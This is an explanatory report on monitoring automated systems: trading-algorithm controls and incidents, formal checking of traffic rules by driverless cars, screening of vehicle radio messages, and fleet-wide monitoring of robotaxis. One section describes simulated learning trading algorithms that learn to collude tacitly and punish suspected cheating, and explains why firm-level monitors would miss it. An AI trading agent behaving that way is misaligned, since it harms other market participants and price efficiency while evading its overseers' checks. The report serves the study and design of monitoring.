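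A statistical test would have added nothing useful in either case. Knight's router broke a rule that a program can check by counting shares, and Citigroup's order exceeded any sensible limit before the first sale. A test of whether Citigroup's algorithm was following its policy would have found no departure, because the algorithm followed its instructions. The same test could have detected the fault in Knight's router, but it would have had to accumulate evidence first, when a single comparison of share counts was enough.

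Statistical monitors are more useful when every order is within the limits but the overall pattern has changed. In the earlier example, an algorithm places 20% of its orders aggressively instead of 10%. Each order has a permitted price and size, so pre-trade controls let it through, but the firm pays more to trade.

ESMA is concerned that recalibrations of an algorithm, each perhaps too small to require a new test, can together amount to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose ten recalibrations raise the share of aggressive orders from 10% to 20%, one percentage point at a time. A monitor that adopts each new version as its reference takes about 8,500 to 14,000 decisions to detect each step, at a threshold of 100. If its reference stays at the last fully tested version and monitoring starts after the last step, it takes only about 104 decisions to detect the change to 20%.

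Machine learning makes such changes more common. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they retrain or modify a machine learning component. It notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

The regulation does not prescribe a statistical method, so a firm could use an anytime-valid test alongside its fixed limits. It would first have to measure the test's detection delay on its own records.

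### What counts as one strategy?

A firm can get the probabilities for a likelihood-ratio test from an approved copy of its own software, but an exchange or a competitor cannot, because firms keep their strategies secret. An outside monitor usually has to rely on a baseline or on general rules of conduct.

Even inside a firm, it may be unclear where one strategy ends and another begins. ESMA warns that some firms may treat trading in many products and on many exchanges as a single strategy, while others may claim to run thousands. How broadly a firm defines a strategy affects how quickly a monitor can detect a departure from it. Suppose an algorithm trades ten stocks equally often, and 10% of its orders in each are aggressive. If that share rises to 20% in one stock, the share across all ten rises only to 11%, and a monitor tracking the combined share needs about 8,500 decisions to detect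 the change.

If each stock has its own monitor, and the threshold is ten times higher to allow for the number of monitors, detection takes about 156 orders in the affected stock, or about 1,560 orders across all stocks. But if the firm splits its records among thousands of strategies, each may have too few orders to provide much evidence.

### When people are slower than the algorithm

Even an alert within five seconds is slow compared with a trading program. At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,400 trades and built up a position of about $12 million in five seconds. Someone would then have had to read the alert, understand it and act. A firm therefore needs automatic blocks for errors that can cause large losses within seconds, but it can leave ambiguous patterns to its staff.

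Too many alerts can also slow people down. In 2018, Citigroup's monitoring tool did not rank alerts by order size, so staff dealt with them one by one. During one incident, they split and resubmitted a large purchase that an exchange had rejected, but did not see the alert for the matching sale until after the closing auction. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

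### Unusual market days

Controls are most likely to fail on unusual days. The Citigroup incident happened on a British bank holiday. The missing price feed affected two safeguards at once: the field the trader checked and the soft block on the order's total value. The block produced only a message that the total could not be found for lack of market data. Treating missing data as a failed check and stopping the order would have been safer.

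Another Citigroup safeguard suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. Although the crisis passed, nobody reviewed the limit again until after the incident, when the firm returned it to 5%. The FCA found that the lower limit would have suspended more of the orders. A firm could avoid this by giving every temporary limit an expiry date.

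### Shutting down without adding to the loss

Kill functionality cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it owned and those it owed. It eventually lost about 7% of this amount.

A false alarm can also expose a firm to losses. For example, an algorithm might be designed to buy $10 million of shares and then sell futures of the same value, so that the firm would lose almost nothing if the market fell. If a monitor shuts the algorithm down between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without the hedge, and a 2% fall costs it $200,000.

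The European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and to have other ways of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. It also allows milder responses, such as adjusting the algorithm. A firm might respond to weak evidence of a problem by reducing the maximum order size, then by allowing only trades that reduce its risk. It might shut the algorithm down only if the evidence becomes strong or the algorithm breaks a hard limit.

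### Records split between firms and exchanges

Each exchange that received part of Citigroup's order could see only the sales in its own market. An order that looks acceptable on each of 13 exchanges may be far too large in total. The broker has the best view of its own orders, so the regulation requires firms to monitor their activity across markets and products. But a broker cannot see what other firms' algorithms are designed to do.

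This makes it harder to prevent the joint sell-off described earlier, in which ten programs all sell after the price falls 2%. If each program belongs to a different firm, no firm can tell from its own records how much the others will sell, so someone with information from all ten would have to set a joint limit.

### Two learning traders hold back

Algorithms at different firms can also learn to compete less with each other, even without communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates this in a market with two traders. In every round, both traders learn the true value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. A third participant trades at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined orders of all three.

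A simplified version shows why the traders would profit from placing smaller orders. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its usual price, and every unit the traders buy raises the price by 1. Each trader's profit is then its own order × (1 − the total order).

| | Orders | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 0.111 each |
| **Both hold back** | 1/4 each | 1/2 | 0.125 each |
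| **Only one holds back** | 1/4 and 3/8 | 5/8 | 0.094 and 0.141 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium. In the second row the traders act like a cartel and earn 12.5% more, but either could earn still more in that round by placing a larger order.

The simulated traders used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-term profit from each order size in each situation. The situation consists of the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. After each round the algorithm updates one estimate:

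$$\text{new} = 0.99 \times \text{old} + 0.01 \times (\text{profit} + 0.95 \times \text{best estimate for the next situation})$$

Each algorithm usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and these random choices become less frequent over time. Neither algorithm can see the other's orders or send it messages, and neither is instructed to cooperate.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions, continuing each until both strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. When there was little random trading, the traders earned about 10% more on average than they would have by competing, which put their profits about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. The market also became less efficient, because informed traders placed smaller orders and so prices reflected less of what they knew.

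This result depended on a large group of other investors who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, whatever the news. With these investors in the market, the informed traders can trade enough for the price to reveal what they are doing.

### Punishment after a noisy alarm

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained in 1984 how firms can sustain this kind of cooperation when they cannot see what the others are doing. In the trading version that Dou and colleagues describe, each trader watches the price. If it moves too far, the traders suspect that somebody has placed a large order, and they all compete hard for a while before holding back again. The threat of losing the extra profit from cooperating discourages each trader from cheating.

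Random trading can also move the price too far and set off a false alarm. The traders have to carry out the punishment anyway, because a threat they never carried out would not deter anyone. In the theoretical equilibrium nobody cheats, so every punishment follows a false alarm.

In the simplified market, noise changes how much punishment is needed to deter cheating. A trader that cheats gains about 0.0156 in one round and loses about 0.0139 in each round of punishment. If traders value profits 5% less for each round they wait, and they detect all cheating without false alarms, one round of punishment is slightly too little to deter cheating, but two are enough.

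Now suppose the alarm detects cheating only half the time and also goes off in 5% of the rounds when nobody cheats. The punishment must then last at least four rounds to deter cheating. On average, the traders hold back for 20 rounds and then compete for four, so they spend a sixth of their time punishing each other even though nobody cheated. They still earn about 10% more than if they always competed. But if cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 10%, even permanent punishment will not deter it.

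The simulated algorithms learned a similar pattern. After training, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected random order. An order equal to 0.25% of a trader's average order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off a false alarm, and both traders switched to aggressive trading in the next round even though neither had cheated. The reaction was about equally strong for all three sizes and much weaker in the following round.

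In Capitaine and colleagues' *Test-then-Punish*, players punish permanently after an alarm, so one false alarm ends their cooperation. Temporary punishment limits this damage but deters cheating less. An operator who suspends an agent after each alarm faces the same trade-off when deciding how long the suspension should last.

### Holding back by mistake

When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy for this kind of punishment, but a learning error still let the algorithms earn more than they would have by competing. A large order sometimes coincides with random trades that turn it into a heavy loss. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's value so much that it rarely tries the order again, so the estimate stays wrong. If luck makes an order look too good, the algorithm keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. This imbalance affects large orders most, so both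 traders end up placing small ones.

A monitor at either firm would find little wrong in either case, because the algorithm stays within its limits, follows its approved learning rule and makes a good profit. A regulator with every trader's records could look for bursts of aggressive trading after large price moves. That would reveal the punishment pattern but not the learning error, which involves no punishment.

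A test for missed gains, such as the payoff test or a calibrated-regret audit, could in principle detect both, because each trader could earn more in the current round with a larger order. But the test would need a good estimate of how the larger order would have changed the price, and heavy random trading would slow detection.

Whether this behaviour counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Traders must earn more than the competitive profit by trading less aggressively, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They point out that existing antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent.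 A regulator could therefore detect the pattern without being able to prove an offence.

The simulations show that such behaviour can arise, but not that it happens in real markets. The main experiments had only two informed traders, and the extra profits shrank as more were added. Learning also took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which at 1,000 rounds a second is between six hours and 19 months. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them, so much of the learning could happen before the first real trade. Whether the learned behaviour would carry over to a real market would depend on how closely the simulated competitors resembled the real ones.

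## How can vehicles check that they and others keep to the rules of the road?

A driverless car can check both its own driving and that of the cars around it against the traffic rules. Most of these rules are hard limits, so one clear violation is enough to show that a car has broken them. But legislators wrote the rules for people. German law, for example, tells drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the car in front, which a computer can check only if somebody turns it into a number.

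### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The first is not to hit another car from behind. To make this exact, they consider a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up until it responds, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

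$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ before it responds and brakes by at least $b_{\min}$ afterwards, while the front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$.

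Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it responds and 124.0 metres while braking. The front car needs 56.3 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 83 metres. The table shows how this gap changes when one assumption changes at a time.

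| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 m |
| Front car brakes by at most 6 m/s² | 64 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 139 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 111 m |

The rear car's monitor can have data on how hard its own car can brake, but not on how hard the car in front can. If the front car brakes harder than the safe-distance formula assumes, the safety guarantee fails. If the formula assumes the worst about every car, traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values used in the formula.

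A monitor should check both the gap and the rear car's response, since the gap may have become unsafe because another car cut in. RSS requires the rear car to brake by at least $b_{\min}$ after the response time until the gap is safe again. For example, if a car cuts in 40 metres ahead at the same speed, the rear car has to start braking within half a second. After about 1.3 seconds of braking at 4 m/s², it has slowed to 25 m/s and the gap is safe.

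If every car in a lane responds properly and none exceeds the assumed braking rate, no car hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this with theorem-proving software and derives monitors from the model used in the proof. The monitors check whether simulated cars behave as assumed in the model.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that test drives cannot replace such rules. To show that a system causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

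### Rules about the order of events

Many traffic rules concern the order of events, so engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) did this for German rules on roads with separate carriageways. They split each rule into a condition and a required behaviour, and wrote the legal exceptions into the condition. One of their rules is the zipper merge, the same turn-taking as in the earlier merge example. Suppose car A follows car B in a lane that continues, and car C is next to A or ahead of it in a lane that ends. Once A and B have passed the merging point, B must not be directly in front of A, because C should have merged between them.

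Translating the law can expose contradictions in it. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives priority to traffic on the main carriageway but also requires the zipper merge, without making either rule an exception to the other. A driver in the ending lane may not force the merge, and courts often divide the blame after an accident.

Signal temporal logic adds measurements and time limits. Suppose a car on a slip road may enter the main road only if the next car behind it there is at least 30 metres back. Let $x_t$ be the distance the merging car still has to travel before it reaches the main road, which becomes negative once it has entered, and let $g_t$ be the gap to the car behind. For a manoeuvre of four seconds, the rule is

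$$G_{[0,4]}\,(x_t \ge 0 \ \lor\ g_t \ge 30)$$

where $G$ means "always" and $\lor$ means "or". The rule's robustness score measures how far the car is from breaking it. For "or", the monitor takes the higher of the two margins, since satisfying one part is enough. For "always", it takes the lowest value over time:

$$\text{score} = \min_{0 \le t \le 4}\ \max(x_t,\ g_t - 30)$$

| Time | Distance left to the main road | Gap to the car behind | Higher margin |
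|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 48 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 43 m | 25 m |
| 2 s | 9 m | 39 m | 9 m |
| 3 s | −8 m | 36 m | 6 m |
| 4 s | −27 m | 35 m | 5 m |

The score is 5, so the car obeyed the rule with 5 metres to spare. If the car behind had been 10 metres closer throughout, the score would have been −5, which would have violated the rule.

The score can warn of a violation before it happens. *μDrive* (2024) describes a system that can intervene in the driving software Apollo and uses such scores to measure the results. In two simulated scenarios, cars crashed at intersections because they did not give way. When the system intervened, Apollo gave way and the scores for the relevant rules stayed above zero.

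These calculations are fast enough for use on the road. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* expresses RSS in signal temporal logic and reports that monitoring is efficient even in heavy traffic.

### How often do people break the rules?

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues tested their formal rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of over 2,500 human-driven vehicles on German motorways. About 37% of the vehicles broke the following-distance rule at some point, 22% broke the speed limit, and 63% broke at least one of the rules tested. Few vehicles broke more than one, since the violation rates for the separate rules add up to only 65%.

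The distance rule in this test was lenient. It was based on a response time of 0.3 seconds and very strong, nearly equal braking by both vehicles, which gives a safe gap of only 11 metres at 30 m/s. The RSS example above requires more than seven times that distance, so a monitor using the example's values would probably flag many more drivers.

Esterle and colleagues found that drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time at a German merge and about 4% of the time at a Chinese one. These are shares of driving time, so they cannot be compared directly with the 37% of vehicles. About one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. Violations of the zipper merge rule were less common, involving about 1% of vehicles in the German recording and over 2% in the Chinese one.

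In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff studied two German intersections. Under their right-of-way rule, a car without priority may be in the area where its path crosses the other car's only if the other car will not arrive there within a second and does not have to brake. The car without priority must also wait half a second after the other car has left. Almost all drivers obeyed this rule.

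About 90% of vehicles in the recordings obeyed the stop-sign rule, which required a complete stop of three seconds. That figure includes the majority of vehicles, which never faced a stop sign. Among the vehicles that did face one, about a fifth or more must have broken the rule. Many drivers rolled slowly past the line, and some stopped just beyond it.

A strict monitor would therefore report much ordinary driving as rule-breaking. Strict rules can also be difficult to obey. Leaving an 83-metre gap in dense traffic encourages other drivers to cut in, and each one forces the car behind to brake again. A car also cannot predict what other road users will do by assuming that everyone obeys the law. *SinD 2.0* (2026) reports that rule-breaking at Chinese intersections varies greatly between cities. Possible wrong-way driving was most common in Xi'an, at 4.28% of motor vehicles.

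### Where should a vague rule draw the line?

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set limits for vague Chinese traffic rules by studying human drivers. They considered a manoeuvre acceptable if it left a safe distance and did not make another driver brake noticeably or swerve.

For example, a car turning left must not interfere with oncoming traffic. The researchers used 341 recorded turns in which the turning car went first to choose a minimum of 3.4 seconds between the two cars' expected arrivals at the point where their paths cross. This limit flagged 9 acceptable turns, a false-alarm rate of 6%, and missed 42 bad ones. The German right-of-way rule measures the margin somewhat differently but requires only one second, so one monitor could accept a turn that another flags.

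For lane changes, the required distance to the car behind depends on the difference in speed. It is 13.6 metres at equal speeds and about 31 metres if the car behind is 5 m/s faster. On 767 recorded lane changes, this limit missed only 8 bad ones but wrongly flagged 160, a false-alarm rate of 24%. Yu and colleagues say a monitor for law enforcement should have few false alarms, yet this rate would be far too high for issuing fines, though it might be acceptable for a log that engineers review later.

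Even a precise rule can produce useless alarms. Chinese law requires at least 50 metres between cars on a highway at speeds below 100 km/h. On congested highways, 84% of vehicles broke this rule and 95% broke a speed rule, mostly because traffic was moving below the legal minimum speed. Only 1.85% of the cases checked at intersections broke the right-of-way rule. An operator looking for unusual behaviour would therefore learn much more from a right-of-way alarm than from a distance alarm in a traffic jam.

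Another approach is to separate clear cases from unclear ones. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project that formalised 111 German rules in two versions each, one to detect clear compliance and the other to detect clear violations. A monitor can refer cases that neither version detects to a person.

### Tests on driverless cars

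Writing every rule by hand is slow, and the law keeps changing. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to work out which Chinese traffic laws apply in a given situation and what they require. The main problem was that the model added links that are not in the law. Without special training, it linked any mention of traffic lights to intersections, and only 19% of its links between laws and features of a traffic situation were correct. Training raised this to 76%, while the model still found 95% of the correct links. A wrong link could make a monitor enforce a law that does not apply.

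The researchers then put a monitor in cars at a national competition for 20 driverless systems. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians, and 17 crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The violation rates do not show how often the systems would break the law in normal traffic. The monitor also received the simulated vehicles' movements directly, so it did not have to detect them with sensors.

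A monitor can also wrongly count a failed drive as compliance with the rules. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests driving software on traffic signs in 29 types of scenario, notes that a car may crash or get stuck before it finishes a manoeuvre. Nobody can tell in that case whether it would have obeyed the sign. The benchmark's main score therefore combines obeying the sign with reaching the destination.

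### Predicting a violation

A car about to merge needs to know whether it will break a rule in the next few seconds. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, developed a monitor that predicts the robustness score and adds a safety margin for errors in the prediction. It works in four steps:

1. Train a program on recorded drives to predict where the vehicles will go.
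2. Run it on separate recordings, the calibration data, and subtract the actual score from the predicted score for each drive. A positive difference means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the $n$ differences from smallest to largest. For an error limit $\delta$, use the one at position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the safety margin $C$.
4. On a new drive, clear the manoeuvre only if the predicted score is greater than $C$.

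With 200 calibration drives and an error limit of 5%, $C$ is the 191st smallest difference. If the new drive comes from the same distribution as the calibration drives, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks. The chance that it is no greater than $C$ is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%:

$$P(\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score} \le C) \ge 1 - \delta$$

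If the margin $C$ is 3 metres in the merging example, the monitor clears the car to merge when the predicted score is 5 metres, but not when it is 2 metres. The guarantee does not depend on how the prediction program works or how accurate it is. However, a poor program will have a large margin, so the monitor will fail to clear many safe manoeuvres.

The error limit here applies to missed violations, whereas the e-value tests limit false alarms. It is an average over all drives, so at most 5% of all drives break the rule and are still cleared. If the monitor clears only half of all drives, up to 10% of the cleared ones could break the rule.

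Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay close to the centre of its lane in a long bend. They ran 200 calibration drives and 100 test drives with each of two steering programs. One cleared drive broke the rule with one program, and none did with the other. With both programs, the difference stayed within the margin on 95 of the 100 test drives, as intended.

Each result applied to one prediction at a fixed moment. A car that makes a new prediction every tenth of a second has many chances to be wrong, as in the earlier example of repeated significance tests. To keep the chance of any error over 100 predictions within 5%, the monitor could allow each prediction a 0.05% chance of error, but it would then need at least 1,999 calibration drives.

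A second version of the method adds a margin to the predicted position at every future moment. This shows engineers which part of a rule is at risk. But the monitor has to divide its error limit among all those moments, so with 200 moments and a total limit of 5%, it needs at least 3,999 calibration drives.

### When other drivers react

The guarantee depends on new drives resembling the calibration drives, and using the monitor can make them differ. Suppose engineers record the calibration data while the monitor only observes, then let it brake the car whenever it cannot confirm that a merge follows the rules. Drivers behind may brake or change lanes in ways that never occurred in the calibration data, so the old margin may be too small. A software update that makes the car merge more assertively could have the same effect.

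The engineers could collect new data with the monitor in control, but these would give a new margin, and the car would again brake at different times. They would have to keep the margin fixed while they tested whether it still worked. They could also use the conformal test martingales described earlier to detect when the calibration data no longer fit.

*SinD 2.0* found that rule-breaking differs between cities, which is another reason for caution, since data from one city may not suit another. Gressenbuch and Althoff note in their work on predicting traffic violations that critical situations are rare and hard to foresee, so the data may also lack the most important ones.

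*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the method to changed conditions. A simple way to allow for a limited change is to use a larger margin. Suppose no event becomes more than 2 percentage points more or less likely than it was during calibration. An engineer who wants a 5% error limit on the road can then calibrate for 3%, which means using the 195th of 200 differences instead of the 191st. The 2 points are hard to justify, because nobody knows how drivers will react to a car they have not yet met.

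When several cars are nearby, the monitor can score each one and use only the lowest score. It then needs one margin for the whole scene and does not have to divide its error limit among the cars. The calibration data must include similar groups of cars, because one driver's braking affects the others.

### Checking messages from other cars

Some cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, often ten times a second. A car that receives these messages can learn about others that its sensors cannot see, but it has to check whether the messages are true. A digital signature can show who sent a message but not whether its contents are correct.

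*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on VeReMi, a public collection of labelled messages. The test includes five kinds of false or misleading message. The table gives checks a receiving car could use for each kind, using the example of a sender that is actually travelling at 30 m/s.

| Problem | What a receiving car can check |
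|---|---|
| The position never changes | After one second, it is 30 m behind where the reported speed implies |
| The positions are random | The car would have to jump between places |
| The speeds are random | Even braking at 8 m/s² changes the speed by only 0.8 m/s between messages |
| The position is always wrong by the same amount | Radar or a camera shows the car somewhere else |
| The messages are late | The time stamp is old, or sensors show the car further along the road |

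Checks based on physics compare a sender's messages with one another, so they cannot detect a constant error in position. To detect one, the receiver needs its own sensors or a report from another car.

A delay in a vehicle's messages can look like a constant error in its reported position. At 30 m/s, a message that is half a second old gives a position 15 metres behind the true one. If the sender slows to 20 m/s, the error from the delay falls to 10 metres, while a constant error stays at 15. The receiver may have to wait for such a change in speed to tell them apart. Even then, the change does not show whether the delay was deliberate or came from a crowded radio channel.

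A low false-alarm rate per message can be misleading. A car that receives ten messages a second from each of 50 others has to check 500 messages a second, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises five false alarms every second. The monitor should add up the evidence about each sender rather than judge each message separately, for instance with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second keeps reporting the same position, the error grows by 3 metres with every message, so a difference that looks like measurement noise at first becomes obvious within a second.

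### Platoons

A platoon is a convoy of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their braking by radio. The RSS formula shows why they depend on the radio messages. If all the vehicles travel at 30 m/s, brake at the same rate and do not speed up before braking, their braking distances are equal, so the safe gap is the speed times the response time. This is 3 metres if a vehicle responds to a radio message within 0.1 seconds, but 15 metres if it relies on its own sensors and takes 0.5 seconds.

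The short gap also depends on the vehicles being able to brake equally hard. If the vehicle in front can brake at 8 m/s² but the one behind at only 6 m/s², the second vehicle needs almost 19 metres more to stop. A platoon's monitor therefore has to check each vehicle's braking ability, which may change with its load or tyres.

Lost messages have a similar effect. With ten messages a second, a gap of 6 metres allows for one lost message but not two in a row. If messages are lost at random, two in a row go missing about every 11 seconds at a loss rate of 10%, and about every 17 minutes at 1%. In practice, losses may come in bursts, for example when a truck blocks the signal.

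The monitor should therefore treat radio silence as a reason to increase the gap. But a vehicle that slows by 2 m/s needs about 4.5 seconds to widen the gap from 6 to 15 metres, and it is at risk until then, so a platoon needs some extra distance before the radio fails.

Checking each pair of vehicles separately can miss a problem in the whole platoon. Suppose the leader brakes gently at 2 m/s² and each vehicle behind it brakes 10% harder than the one in front. The difference between neighbours is small, but the tenth follower brakes at 5.2 m/s². The operator therefore also needs a limit on how much braking may increase along the platoon, and the monitor needs data from every vehicle to check it.

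To combine their data, vehicles need accurate clocks and a common way to describe positions. A clock error of 0.1 seconds shifts a vehicle's apparent position by 3 metres at 30 m/s, which equals the entire gap between vehicles in the most tightly spaced platoon. The monitor also needs to track where each report came from, so that it doesn't count one car's observation three times when two other cars repeat it.

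## What does watching a whole driverless fleet reveal?

The cars in a driverless fleet usually run the same software, so a flaw in one car is probably in all of them. A monitor inside each car can check whether that car follows the traffic rules, but it cannot detect that other cars keep making the same mistake, or that the cars are getting in one another's way. To detect these problems, the operator has to combine the records of every car.

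Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, and their software makes a certain dangerous mistake about once in a million miles. The fleet will make the mistake about four times a week, but any one car will make it only about once in 19 years, so a single car's record will probably look clean.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas and gives over half a million rides a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride. Videos on social media showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

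Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each ask for help once per hour of driving on average, and 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute. The workers can handle 40 requests a minute and receive about 17. If a power cut makes each car ask once every ten minutes of driving instead, the queue grows until about 600 cars are waiting, for 15 minutes each, and only 400 are moving.

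Every car in this example does what its operator intended, so the operator needs a limit on the cars as a group, such as a maximum number waiting for an answer. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

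Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. In its account, Waymo does not say when staff noticed the backlog or how long the response took. Waymo then began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The old procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, so only another large one would fully test the new procedure.

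### How many miles does it take to notice a rare event?

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose the normal rate is $\lambda_0$ per million miles, and the monitor tests for a higher rate $\lambda_1$. After $N$ crashes in $x$ million miles, the evidence is

$$E = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{N} e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)x}$$

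This is the likelihood ratio from the order-placement example, with miles in place of decisions. Each crash raises the ratio, and each mile without one lowers it slightly. As before, an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 1%.

Suppose the normal rate is one crash per million miles and the monitor tests for a doubling. If the rate really has doubled since monitoring began, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

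$$2\ln 2 - 1 = 0.386$$

per million miles. It takes about 4.605/0.386 = 12 million miles to reach the threshold. The next table shows how this distance changes for more common and rarer events, and how long the invented fleet of 4,000 cars would take to cover it.

| Normal rate of the event | Miles to detect a doubling | Time for the fleet | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 12,000 | Half an hour | 24 |
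| 1 per million miles | 12 million | 3 weeks | 24 |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 1.2 billion | Nearly 6 years | 24 |

In each case, the alarm comes after about 24 events, when 12 would be normal. If the events are fatal crashes, about 12 more than normal have happened before the monitor detects the change. An operator therefore cannot rely on counting fatal crashes to find out that a fleet has become more dangerous.

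A larger increase is much easier to detect. If the normal rate is one crash per million miles, and the rate rises tenfold and the monitor tests for a tenfold rise, the evidence grows by 10 ln 10 − 9 = 14.0 per million miles. The alarm then comes after about 330,000 miles and three or four crashes. For an event that normally happens once per 100 million miles, the alarm comes after 33 million miles, which the fleet covers in about eight weeks.

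Eight weeks may still be too long, because the software keeps changing. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next, and a version can be replaced before the fleet has driven enough miles for the monitor to evaluate it.

Events in a fleet are also not always independent. In one incident described below, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the same area on the same day. In a test for a doubled rate, each event doubles the evidence, so seven multiply it by 128, even though all seven may come from one confusing layout of cones. If so, the test's limit on false alarms no longer holds. An operator could count all the entries at one construction site as a single event, and route other cars away after the first entry.

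### Can hard braking stand in for crashes?

If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, an operator can detect a doubling across the fleet within an hour. This makes hard braking an attractive warning sign for crashes, but the operator has to show that when a software update changes the rate of hard braking, the crash rate changes in the same direction and by a predictable amount. Evidence that drivers who often brake hard also crash more often is not enough to show this.

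Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 hard stops per million miles, and one of them ends in a crash. An update then makes the cars brake later, so they make only 500 hard stops per million miles, but two of those end in crashes. The crash rate has doubled, even though the warning sign, the rate of hard stops, has fallen by half. Conversely, an update that makes cars brake hard for a child they would previously have hit would raise the rate of hard stops while making the cars safer.

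A warning sign that predicts crashes by human drivers may also not predict crashes by software, and one that works for an old software version may not work for a new one. An operator could choose the warning sign using past updates, then test whether it predicts how later updates affect crashes. Serious crashes are so rare that this test may only be possible for minor collisions.

Some dangerous mistakes involve no hard braking. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus leaves no abrupt maneuver in its record, so the operator also needs to count violations of specific rules.

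### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must generally wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces this to a software release of August 20.

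The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. All 3,067 affected cars had the same flaw.

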